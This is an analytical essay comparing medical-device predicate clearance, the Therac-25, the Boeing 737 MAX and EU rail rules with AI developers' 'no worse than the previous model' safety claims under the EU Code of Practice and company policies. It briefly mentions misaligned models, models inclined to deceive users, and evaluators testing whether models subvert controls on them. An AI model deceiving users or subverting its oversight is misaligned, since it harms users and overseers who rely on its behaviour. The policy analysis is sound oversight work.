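*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (Kadakia et al., 2023) examined 156 devices that had been cleared through 510(k) and had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious recall category, for faults that are likely to cause grave harm or death. Of the 127 devices with identifiable predicates, 56 (44%) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own. Of the original 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 newer ones, and 50 of the 104 had at least one descendant with a Class I recall.

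These percentages can't measure the risk of relying on a recalled predicate, because the study started from devices that had failed. The researchers therefore compared devices cleared on recalled predicates with a matched group. The devices with recalled predicates had 6.4 times the risk of a later Class I recall (95% interval, 3.6 to 11.4).

The absolute risk may still be small. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, counted Class I recalls for 11 of 3,194 devices, or 0.3%. If that were the normal rate, a rate 6.4 times as high would be about 2%, and the great majority of devices with recalled predicates would never have a Class I recall. The 6.4-fold association also doesn't prove that the choice of predicate caused the extra recalls. Some kinds of device are harder to make safe, and matching may not have removed all of that difference. But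 the association is useful for deciding which devices deserve a closer look, whatever its cause.

Medical Xpress (2023) quotes Joseph Ross, a professor of medicine at Yale, as saying that only Congress can close this loophole.

### Would full approval have done better?

Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, reviewed 28,556 devices and found that those with premarket approval were 2.7 times as likely to be recalled at any given time as those with 510(k) clearance, and 7.3 times as likely to have a high-risk recall. Critics of 510(k) often point out that most recalled devices were cleared through it, which was true of 97% of the recalled devices in this study.

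Both results can be true because far more devices go through 510(k). Suppose 990 of every 1,000 devices have 510(k) clearance, and 10% of them are recalled, compared with 27% of the other 10. That makes 99 recalls of 510(k) devices and about 3 of the others, so 510(k) devices account for 97% of recalls despite their lower recall rate.

This is a fair defence of the pathway against the 97% figure, but it doesn't show that comparison is the safer method. Premarket approval is used for the most dangerous devices, which would probably have more serious recalls under any system. A fair test would require sending similar devices through both routes.

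Premarket approval also misses many problems. Maryam Mooghali and colleagues examined 193 high-risk devices approved between 2014 and 2023. According to RAPS, they found that most characteristics of the devices and their trials had no significant association with later recalls, and concluded that regulators need strong monitoring after a device goes on sale. This helps explain why national joint registries were so valuable with the ASR XL. They recorded outcomes for patients with every kind of hip implant, so anyone could compare the new implant with the rest.

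### The FDA's advice on choosing a predicate

In 2018 the FDA considered publicising devices that relied on predicates more than ten years old, to push companies towards newer ones. It dropped the idea after public comments. An old implant may have years of patient data, whereas a recent software device is more likely to have modern protection against hacking. AI developers face a similar choice between an older model with a longer record and a newer one that may have better safeguards.

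The FDA's 2023 guidance recommends four practices for choosing a predicate, the older device to which a new one is compared. The company should choose a predicate that the FDA cleared using well-established test methods. It should check the agency's databases for injuries, deaths and malfunctions, avoid predicates with unresolved safety problems, and avoid those with a recall caused by their design. If no predicate meets all four criteria, the company should explain how its new device deals with the chosen predicate's known faults.

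If the FDA's public databases link an infusion pump to many battery failures that injured people, the FDA recommends that makers of new pumps choose a different predicate. Doctors and competitors can search these databases too. Users of language models have no close equivalent, so they can't easily look up whether the reference model in a system card has a bad record.

The advice isn't binding, and the FDA's web page still marked it as a draft in March 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026 (FY2026)* says that the agency aims to act on 80% of its drafts within three years after comments close, which for this one would be around December 2026. Acting can include withdrawing the draft, which some companies want. *Commentors ask FDA to withdraw 510(k) and thermal effects guidances* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the device maker Abbott and the trade group AdvaMed objected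 that the document adds requirements with no basis in the law and makes the FDA's decisions harder to predict. Their legal objection has some merit, because the law permits many of the predicates that the draft discourages, which is also why critics want the law changed.

### Predicate chains for AI devices

Companies have used 510(k) for most of the AI devices they sell in the US, such as software that looks for signs of disease in scans. In a 2023 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Urs Muehlematter, Christian Bluethgen and Kerstin Vokinger traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021. More than a third had an immediate predicate that didn't use AI. In radiology, the AI's task often changed from one device in the chain to the next.

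A non-AI predicate can be reasonable if both products measure the same thing and the company tests the new one well. For example, a program that outlines a tumour automatically can be compared with one in which a doctor draws the outline. But the older product's record provides little information about failures specific to AI, such as poor results on scans from a hospital whose equipment was missing from the training data. The study found that only a few recalls so far might have involved the AI components, though most of the devices were still quite new.

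Generative AI makes the comparison harder. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's early thinking about devices that accept open-ended questions and can give different answers to similar ones. Many use another company's general AI model, with little information available about how it works. If that company updates its model, the device can change even if its maker does nothing. A predicate device of this kind would be as unstable as the reference models in some system cards.

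The FDA suggests testing such devices much as medical schools test doctors, with an examination of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from clinical conditions. This would judge a device against a required level of competence, so it would depend less on comparison with a predicate. The FDA invited comments on the paper until October 19 (FDA, 2026), and the paper does not commit the agency to any action. According to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026), the FDA plans to draft guidance on generative AI and finish its guidance on AI-enabled devices in the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

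### Therac-25

Code that is harmless in one machine can be deadly in another. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive radiation overdoses. At least three died of their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner reconstructed the events in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

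AECL had earlier worked on two similar machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20. Both had hardware interlocks, circuits and mechanical devices that stop the beam if the settings are dangerous, whatever the computer does. For the Therac-25, AECL reused some of the earlier software, gave the computer more responsibility for safety and left out some of the interlocks. The new machine reached US hospitals through 510(k).

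The Therac-25 could treat patients with a weak beam of electrons or with X-rays, which it produced by firing an electron beam about 100 times stronger at a metal target. In 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, selected X-rays by mistake and quickly changed the entry to electrons. The machine took about eight seconds to set its magnets, and part of the software did not register the correction during that time. The machine moved the target out of the way, as it should for electrons, but kept the beam at X-ray strength.

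The Therac-20's software had the same fault. A physicist at the University of Chicago had noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses when students entered settings in unusual ways. After he heard about the accidents in Texas, he traced the blown fuses to that fault. A separate circuit had shut off the beam each time, so nobody was hurt.

Suppose, for illustration, that the old machine's software puts it in a dangerous state once in 10,000 treatments, and the interlocks catch 999 of every 1,000 such cases. Patients then get an overdose once in 10 million treatments, and there is about a 90% chance that a million treatments will pass without one. A new machine with the same software but no interlocks would give an overdose once in 10,000 treatments. The old machine's clean record accurately reflects how safe the software and interlocks are together, but not how safe the software is alone.

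AECL's 1983 safety analysis couldn't reveal this because it left out programming errors. AECL assumed that testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them enough. AI developers do better when they test a model without its outside safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. A model with a good record behind classifiers could still behave badly in a product that lacks them, and no one could tell that from the record alone.

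AECL also claimed that a repair had made its machine safer than the earlier version. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers couldn't reproduce the fault. They suspected a switch that reported the position of the machine's turntable, changed the design, and told users that safety had improved by a factor of at least 100,000. Four more overdoses followed the change. The calculation may have been right for the switch, but nobody had shown that the switch caused the accident.

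In Tyler, the hospital's physicist and the operator worked at the machine until they could reproduce the error message. AECL's engineers had failed to do so, and succeeded only after the physicist explained that the operator had to enter the data quickly. Although the hospital had no access to the source code, having the machine was enough to refute the manufacturer's belief that an overdose was impossible. A user who suspects that a withdrawn AI model had a dangerous fault can't run it to find out.

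The final repairs included an independent hardware circuit that could shut off the beam, much like the protection on the older machines.

### Software changes that the maker judges first

When a company updates the software in a cleared device, federal rules require a new 510(k) only if the update could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or makes a major change to the intended use. The company makes the initial decision itself. If it decides that it doesn't need a new 510(k), it records its reasons in its own files and releases the update.

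The FDA's guidance on software changes (2017) sets out questions for deciding whether an update to a device needs a new submission. An update that only strengthens cybersecurity, or only returns the device to its cleared specification, usually doesn't need one. A new submission is usually needed if the update introduces a new way for the device to cause serious harm, requires a new protection against such harm, or could significantly affect the device's clinical performance.

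Anthropic's rule on risk discussions is similar in that the company itself judges whether a new model needs one. With medical devices, though, the FDA can legally inspect a manufacturer's files and order a device off the market if the manufacturer judged wrongly. This gives manufacturers a reason to be careful, even though the public can't check each decision.

The guidance also covers small changes that add up. A company compares each update with the version that the FDA most recently cleared, and has to consider all the changes since then together. If ten updates each slow an alarm by half a second, the company has to ask whether an alarm five seconds slower than the cleared one could hurt somebody, even if the tenth update is barely slower than the ninth.

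Since December 2022, US law has let medical device companies agree on changes with the FDA in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the company describes the changes it intends to make, how it will make and test them, and why the device will remain safe. If the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission. For example, a company might propose to retrain its scan-reading software every six months and release the new version only if it finds at least 90% of tumours on a fixed set of scans and doesn't get worse for any patient group listed in the plan.

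Congress added a condition that AI developers could adopt. Another company that uses such a device as a predicate must compare its product with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version later changed under the plan. The reference is therefore a fixed version that an independent party has examined.

Abbott and AdvaMed, which wanted the FDA to withdraw its advice on predicates, supported further guidance on change plans. These plans suit devices with a narrow task, where the company can list the possible changes and say what counts as failure. They would be much harder to write for a general AI model that gains abilities its developer didn't predict. Still, a developer could use a change plan for routine updates and do a full assessment of any model that falls outside it.

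### Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first certified the Boeing 737 in 1967. Fifty years later, it certified the 737 MAX as a changed version of that aircraft. Under the rules for changed aircraft, changed parts and the areas they affect generally have to meet current standards, while other parts can often meet older ones. Two MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

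The MAX had larger engines, mounted further forward, which made its nose tend to rise in some manoeuvres. Boeing added flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In both accidents, a false reading from a single sensor repeatedly activated MCAS, and the pilots couldn't recover.

Boeing described MCAS to the FAA as a modification of the speed trim system, an existing function on earlier 737s. The US House transportation committee's investigation, published in September 2020, found the record of a 2013 Boeing meeting where participants worried that presenting MCAS as a new function would mean more certification work and more pilot training.

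The comparison with speed trim hid important differences. During development, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and increased how far it could move the tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. On earlier 737s, a pilot could stop the automatic system from pushing the nose down by pulling back on the control column. That didn't work against MCAS, because it had to operate while the pilot was pulling back. As with the Therac-25, engineers had removed a protection that limited the harm from errors in the earlier system.

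In October 2019, a review team with members from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities reported that the FAA had never evaluated MCAS as a complete function, because information about it was spread across separate documents. The team wanted regulators to assess how each change affects the whole aircraft, including its crew, because a list of differences can miss how a new part interacts with old ones. It also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety requirements.

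The US National Transportation Safety Board found a related weakness in Boeing's tests. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise unwanted MCAS movements and respond correctly. Its simulator tests reproduced those movements but not the sensor failure that caused them in the accidents and also set off several alarms. The tests therefore made the pilots' task easier than it would be in flight.

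A committee appointed by the US Department of Transportation disagreed, concluding in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft wouldn't have brought stricter scrutiny or a safer design. This is plausible for MCAS, which was new and had to meet current standards anyway. The FAA could have examined it properly under the existing rules if Boeing had described it fully. But certifying the MAX as a version of an existing aircraft did let it keep an older cockpit alert system that didn't meet the current standard, because the FAA accepted that changing it would be impractical.

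A developer that calls a new AI model "largely the same" as the last one can make the mistake Boeing made with MCAS. The new model may use the same safeguards as its predecessor, and each may pass its old test. But if the new model can now work alone for hours, the developer still has to check whether those safeguards work over that time, when nobody is reading every step.

### The European rail rule

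European railways have a stricter procedure for comparisons. Regulation 402/2013 of the European Commission applies when a company makes a significant change to a railway system, for example by installing new signalling. The company can show that a risk is acceptable by following recognised codes of practice, by estimating the risk directly, or by comparing the new system with a "reference system". It can use the comparison only if the reference system meets four conditions:

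- it has proved in use that its level of safety is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval today;
- it has similar functions and interfaces;
- people use it under similar operating conditions;
- they use it under similar environmental conditions.

The company makes the comparison one hazard at a time. If the new system differs from the reference, the company must show separately that it is at least as safe, and if it can't, it must add protections. An independent assessment body then reviews the work, and the company must justify any disagreement with the body's conclusions in writing. When deciding whether a change is significant, the company must also consider recent changes it had judged insignificant, which makes it harder for small changes to add up to a significant one unnoticed.

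None of the three products described above would easily have met these conditions. Surgeons had abandoned the oldest ancestors of the ASR XL hip, which had proved unacceptable in use. The Therac-20 had a good record, but separate hardware handled part of the protection, so its software had a different function. The older 737 had an excellent record, but regulators would no longer have approved some of its equipment in a new design.

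An AI comparison could already meet some of the conditions. A developer can realistically keep functions and interfaces similar when it replaces one chat model with another in the same product, with the same tools and time limits. The switch from GPT-5.5 Instant to GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT is fairly close to this case, at least at the lowest reasoning setting. A coding assistant that gains access to a company's servers would need a separate analysis of that access.

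The rail rule's requirement for similar operating conditions would rule out some of the comparisons in system cards, or restrict them to certain hazards. Anthropic made the kind of adjustment the rule requires when it switched from Mythos Preview to Opus 4.7 as the reference for the risks of general access. The rule's environmental condition, which covers things like weather for a train, loosely corresponds to the world around a model. If criminals have better tools than they had a year ago, the old model's record comes from an easier environment.

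Proof in use is difficult for AI, even though a popular model quickly accumulates a lot of use. If people send it 2 billion queries in two months and none leads to a certain harm, the true rate is probably below 1.5 per billion. But this holds only if someone would have noticed each case. A model that gives dangerous medical advice may leave no trace that the developer can see, and an attacker it helped in its first week might take a year to act. Opus 5 had been on sale for 60 days when Anthropic released Opus 5.5 and compared it with Opus 5. That may be long enough to reveal a common fault, but it is far too short for harms that develop slowly. A model used only internally has no record under public conditions.

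Where no authority approves AI models, there is no exact equivalent to the requirement that the reference would still qualify today. A developer could check the old model against its current safety policy and publish the result. That check would have mattered for Opus 5, whose risk rating depended on Fable 5's. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI also set their own conditions for reference models.

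Independent assessment is feasible, since outside groups such as the UK AI Security Institute already test some models before release. To check a "no worse than our previous model" claim, though, an assessor needs access to both models, a record of earlier small changes and permission to publish unfavourable findings. A rail company has to pay for an independent assessment before it can put a significant change into service, whereas AI developers mostly decide for themselves whether to invite an assessor and what the assessor may see.

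## What current AI rules allow a developer to do with the claim

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced AI models can promise to let independent evaluators test each new model before release. They may still skip those tests if they judge the model to be no more dangerous than an earlier one. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out both the promise and the exception.

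The Code is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, with xAI signing only the safety chapter. Meta announced that it wouldn't sign, according to CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act.

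The safety chapter covers "systemic" risks, which are large-scale harms that come specifically from the most capable models. Developers must always assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They compare a model with an earlier one for one risk at a time, so a developer could use one reference model for biological risks and another for cyberattacks.

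### Which models can serve as the reference

The Code calls the earlier model a "safe reference model". A model qualifies if it was on the market before July 10, 2025, when the Commission published the chapter, or if it has been through a full risk assessment. In the second case, the developer must have found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

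The developer also needs "sufficient visibility" into the reference model's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes that developers have this visibility for their own models. It assumes the same for another company's model only if the developer has everything needed for a full assessment, including the weights, so Anthropic could hardly use a closed OpenAI model as its reference. Finally, there must be no other reasonable grounds to believe that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

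None of these conditions concerns what outsiders can see or run. A fully assessed reference model doesn't have to be on sale, so a restricted model like Mythos Preview could serve as the reference once the AI Office had received the report on it.

The exception for older models resembles the one in US medical device law for products sold before 1976. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a statement in which the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market in July 2025. All three can qualify as reference models without a full assessment under the Code. Yet Anthropic had released Opus 4 with stricter protections because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the company's weapons threshold. A new model with weaker protections should fail the comparison with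 Opus 4, but only because the Code has a separate condition on safeguards.

The exception is of little use for today's leading models, which are more capable than anything from mid-2025 and would fail the Code's benchmark condition. It could still help a developer that releases a small, cheap model about as capable as an old flagship, even if nobody outside the company ever tested the flagship for the risk in question.

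According to the European Commission, the AI Office can enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for models that already existed on August 2, 2025. Between those dates, a developer could justify a new model that is subject to enforcement by comparing it with an old one that isn't.

### When a new model counts as "similarly safe or safer"

The new model has to meet three conditions of its own:

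- the developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about than with the reference model;
- the new model's scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" are all equal to or lower than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error";
- the developer knows of no difference between the models, including in their safeguards, that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk is materially higher.

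The condition on new routes to harm should cover some changes in how people use a model. For example, when Anthropic compared Opus 4.8 with Mythos Preview, general access gave a misaligned model two more ways to cause a catastrophe.

The benchmark condition treats a higher score as a sign of greater danger, so it is mainly about capability. That makes sense for misuse but is less helpful for loss of control, because a less capable model may be more inclined to misbehave. Most of the protection against loss of control therefore has to come from the condition on known differences. A developer that looks less hard will know of fewer differences, but the Code limits this problem by requiring internal tests of the new model's tendencies as well as its capabilities.

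The requirement that *all* scores be equal or lower is strict. If two models are equally capable and the developer runs five independent benchmarks, the new model has about a 3% chance of scoring below the reference on all five (1/2⁵, ignoring ties). The requirement therefore needs some allowance for chance, but the Code doesn't specify how large a "negligible" margin may be.

The phrase is also ambiguous. It could mean that the developer may ignore any increase small enough to be due to chance. Suppose both models answer about 60% of a 200-question benchmark correctly. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95% margin of error for the difference is 9.6 percentage points. A new model could then score nine points higher and still qualify, and a smaller benchmark would allow an even larger increase. The phrase could instead mean that the margin of error itself has to be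 negligible. Reducing it to one point would take about 18,400 questions, which is too many for a light-weight benchmark. Fewer would be enough if both models answer the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones.

Other parts of the Code favour the stricter reading. The developer must run these benchmarks under the Code's general rules for evaluations, which require "high scientific and technical rigour". Samwald and colleagues list large enough samples and measurements of statistical power (a test's chance of detecting a real difference) as examples of how to show this rigour. The developer must also add a "sufficiently wide safety margin" to allow for measurement errors and missing information about the reference model.

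This safety margin makes the test harder to pass, unlike the margin in a non-inferiority test, which allows some worsening. One natural way to combine the two is:

(s_new − s_ref) + u ≤ e

Here s_new and s_ref are the two models' benchmark scores, u is the safety margin for uncertainty and e is the largest increase that counts as negligible. If the reference scores 60%, u is 4 points and e is 1 point, the new model may score at most 57%. This is nearly the same as requiring the upper end of the confidence interval for the score difference to stay below e. But the developer chooses both u and e, and the Code also lets it disregard "minor increases" in capability that don't materially raise the risk. To apply that clause, the developer has to judge whether an increase materially raises the risk, which the benchmark was meant to help measure.

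The Code is clearer about which versions to compare. Its glossary defines "model" in comparisons as a single version. A change in tools or safeguards makes a different version, so a result for an ordinary model wouldn't automatically cover a Pro version. A developer also can't easily rely on refusals to lower the new model's benchmark scores. The Code requires strong elicitation and tells developers to give their testers enough engineering support to fix refusals that make capabilities look lower than they are. A claim like "Fable 5 is no better at hacking than Opus 4.8" is true only because classifiers intercept the requests, so it would probably not satisfy the benchmark condition.

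### What the developer may then leave out

Even if a model counts as "similarly safe or safer", the developer must assess its risks and determine that they are acceptable in absolute terms. The comparison lets the developer do this with less outside involvement.

| Normal duty | Who would otherwise get the information | When the comparison removes the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation as part of the full assessment | Qualified outside evaluators and, through their reports, the AI Office | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
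| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Independent researchers | For each risk on which the model qualifies |
| A new report every six months, if the model is among the developer's most capable | The AI Office | If the model qualifies on every risk the developer identified |
| A published summary of the model's report, where necessary to assess or reduce the risk | The public | If the model qualifies, with no mention of how many risks |

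The exemption from giving access after release may harm outsiders the most. Without it, the developer has to give an adequate number of independent evaluators access to the most capable version on the market, its written reasoning, if available, and the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The developer may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. Outsiders need these conditions to test the new model seriously, even without access to the reference model.

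Under the publication rule in the last row, it is unclear whether a model is exempt if it counts as similarly safe for manipulation but is clearly more dangerous for biology. The rule on six-monthly reports includes the words "each identified systemic risk", so a developer could argue that the drafters deliberately left them out of the publication rule. The better reading is that the model has to qualify on every risk, because under the Code, signatories are to interpret it in light of its aim of assessing and reducing systemic risk.

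CSET criticised the limits on publication for significantly reducing public scrutiny. Under the reference-model rule, the Code requires neither outside testing nor a public summary when a developer releases a model on the strength of a comparison, though both may happen when the developer considers the new model more dangerous than the last. A mistaken comparison is hard to discover because it removes the requirement for the outside tests most likely to expose the mistake.

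A decent argument for the exemption is that outside testing takes time and qualified evaluators are scarce. The Code suggests that evaluators need at least 20 business days for most kinds of test. Anthropic released Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 about eight weeks apart, so outside testing of each would take up half the interval. Testing a slightly cheaper copy of an existing model could also keep evaluators from testing a more dangerous one. The argument is strongest when outsiders have already tested the reference model thoroughly, and weak when the reference model qualifies only because of its age.

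During the drafting of the Code, the European technology policy think tank interface wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if the developer couldn't find a qualified assessor within four weeks. The final Code exempts developers who can't find one after an early search, such as a public call lasting 20 business days, but it also keeps the exemption for similarly safe models. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, complained that an earlier draft had considerably diluted the safeguards, though it welcomed changes that made it harder for developers to exclude themselves from outside assessment.

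Developers often publish more than the Code requires. Anthropic and OpenAI have both issued long system cards for models they judged no more dangerous than earlier ones. But a company could stop doing so without breaking this part of the Code.

### Whether the rule prevents chains of comparisons

Suppose outsiders test Heron 1 fully. The developer then releases Heron 2 without outside tests, on the grounds that it is similar to Heron 1, and wants to do the same with Heron 3 because it is similar to Heron 2. The developer may use Heron 2 as the new reference model only if Heron 2 has "completed the full systemic risk assessment".

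The developer could argue that it has done everything the assessment required, because the duty to involve outside evaluators includes an exception and the developer used it. Heron 2 could then become the reference for Heron 3, and so on. If each release is allowed to score one percentage point higher than the last on a test of dangerous biology, and Heron 1 scored 40%, Heron 6 could score 45% without any outsider having tested a model since Heron 1.

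Another passage suggests the opposite. If a reference model loses its status, the developer may have to complete the "previously exempted and/or reduced parts" of the assessment for the model that relied on it. This implies that the later model hadn't completed the full assessment. If so, Heron 2 couldn't serve as a reference, and the developer would have to compare Heron 3 with Heron 1. With the same one-point margin, no later model could score above 41% until the developer fully assessed a new reference.

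The second reading is more convincing because it gives the word "full" a meaning and keeps small increases from adding up. The text doesn't settle which reading is right, but the AI Office could easily do so in guidance. Even on the looser reading, the developer must find each model's risks acceptable in absolute terms. This should stop a chain before it reaches an unacceptable risk, if the developer's own assessments are right.

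Models from before July 2025 are a problem on either reading because they can serve as references without any assessment under the Code. Forbidding chains of comparisons only ensures that every comparison is with the same unassessed model.

### When the reference loses its status

If new evidence shows that a reference model was more dangerous than its developer thought, EU rules give the developer six months either to find another suitable reference for each model that relied on it or to complete the duties it had skipped. Few of the companies' own comparisons have such a deadline. But the change in Anthropic's alignment risk rating that undermined the rating for Opus 5 probably wouldn't have triggered the EU deadline, because a developer may still consider a "low" risk acceptable.

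GPT-4.5 spent less than six months in OpenAI's API, so a developer could withdraw a model before the six-month deadline without ever having arranged the missing tests. If chains are allowed, the delays could add up. Suppose Heron 1 loses its status, and Heron 2 keeps its own status as a reference until its six months run out. Heron 3 would then have another six months, for a total of a year.

Until the deadline, a developer can put off mainly the outside testing and publication, but it must still act on known dangers. If it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for a model's safety has been materially undermined, it must update its report to the AI Office within a reasonable time. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it must add protections, restrict the model or withdraw it.

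### What the AI Office can check

The public may see nothing, so much of the checking falls to the AI Office. The developer must explain to the office how both models meet the conditions and why no outside evaluator took part. The report must also include all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The AI Office can ask for more samples and for detailed documents on the model and its tests. The developer must keep these documents for at least ten years after release.

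These records could include many details that outsiders can't determine, such as how many prompts the developer used and which answers the grader marked as unsafe. But they are still the developer's records of its own tests. The Code doesn't require the developer to keep the reference model in working order, so it may be impossible to rerun the test by the time somebody doubts a result.

The AI Office may also get the comparison late. The developer normally submits its report by the time it releases the model, but it can take up to 15 business days longer if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. In that case, it must send an interim report with its reasons for releasing the model. The detailed justification of the comparison belongs to a different part of the report, so it could arrive three weeks after release.

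Checking such reports takes expert staff. In their July 2025 statement, the experts who led the drafting of the Code warned that the AI Office had excellent staff but too few of them. They wanted the European Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and issue continuing guidance on how to comply. The Commission says the AI Office will review the Code at least every two years. The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the Code consistently. Either the review or the taskforce could produce a number for the "negligible" margin.

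### A comparison that outsiders can check

The Code also lets developers compare a model with one that nobody can withdraw. Developers normally have to protect their models from theft, but the Code exempts a model if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief would gain little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

Outsiders can download the open model, turn off its safeguards and test it without a time limit. If they can also use the developer's model, they can run both on the same day with the same prompts. They may still underestimate the developer's model if its safeguards are on. The Code also doesn't specify which capabilities have to be inferior, and a model that is weaker overall could be stronger at biology. Outsiders who suspect this can look for evidence, which they often can't do when the reference is one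 of the developer's own restricted models.

### Anthropic's trigger for a new analysis

Companies have also written comparisons into their own policies. Anthropic's policy requires it to publish an analysis of a model that is "significantly more capable" than the strongest model it has already analysed. Unlike a comparison with the previous release, this prevents small improvements from adding up indefinitely without an analysis. Suppose Anthropic treats three points on its capability index as significant, and the strongest model it has analysed scores 160. A new model scoring 162 wouldn't need an analysis. If the next one scores 164, it would, because it is four points above the model that scored 160, even though it is only two points above its predecessor.

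The rule is weaker in other ways. "Significantly" sets no numerical margin, and the reference model can be one that outsiders have never used, as with Model 2. Because the rule depends on capability, an equally capable model that is more inclined to deceive its users wouldn't trigger it. The EU's condition on known differences is broader because it also covers a model's tendencies and safeguards.

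### OpenAI's provision on rivals

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework includes a provision that uses a rival's model as the reference. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires for its own models in that area. It first has to rigorously confirm the release and the lack of comparable safeguards, and judge that the reduction wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also has to announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

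The argument is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model prevent little harm if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere. This may be true, but it depends on what the attackers would otherwise do. Suppose people make 1,000 harmful attempts with OpenAI's model, whose safeguards let 1% through, while a rival's let 10% through. If OpenAI relaxed its safeguards to let 9% through, they would still be stricter than the rival's, but successful attempts on its model would rise from 10 to 90. The overall risk would stay the same only if the additional 80 would have succeeded with the rival's model anyway.

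If both products are public, outsiders could check part of this claim fairly easily by trying the same attacks on each and seeing which resists better. They would find it much harder to estimate how many attackers would switch from one product to the other. The promise to stay ahead of the rival also sets a low minimum. If every developer had such a provision, one careless company could give all the others a reason to relax their safeguards to just above its level.

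OpenAI couldn't easily use this argument to obtain the EU exemptions. It would rarely have the required visibility into a rival's closed model, and a dangerous model with poor safeguards is unlikely to count as a "safe" reference.

### New and modified models in California

A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A new model needs a report even if it is no more dangerous than the last. For an update, the developer has to compare the modified version with the original to decide whether a report is required.

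Large developers must explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial. Outsiders can therefore judge the criterion, but they may be unable to check how the developer applied it once the original version is gone. For example, the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant did better than the May version on self-harm but worse on sexual content involving minors. Whether an update like this is "substantial" depends on whether the developer's criterion covers behaviour or only the amount of retraining.

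## Ways to check the claim without releasing the reference model

Outsiders can check a "no worse than our previous model" claim without having the reference model, as long as they have a trustworthy result from it. The most direct way to get one is for an independent evaluator to run both models on the developer's computers, so that the weights stay there. The developer supplies the two snapshots, and the evaluator uses its own prompts and grading rules and publishes the difference in the models' results.

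Because one team runs both models under the same settings, nobody can blame a bad result on a stricter grader or different prompts. Readers still have to trust the evaluator, and the evaluator needs some assurance that the developer loaded the right snapshots. The method also takes a lot of skilled staff time and gives more people access to a secret model. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models, though it believed they hadn't reached anything sensitive.

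### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same, with "employee-like access". Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes a pledge to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that a METR team had begun work. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute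 in public without revealing the redacted text.

That should be enough access to run a public Claude model beside an internal one such as Model 2, although the announced terms don't promise such a comparison. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. This is unfortunate, because the small gap between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview in biology makes an outside test matter most there.

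Financial ties are a further concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work. Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

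OpenAI named four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains models by reward. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

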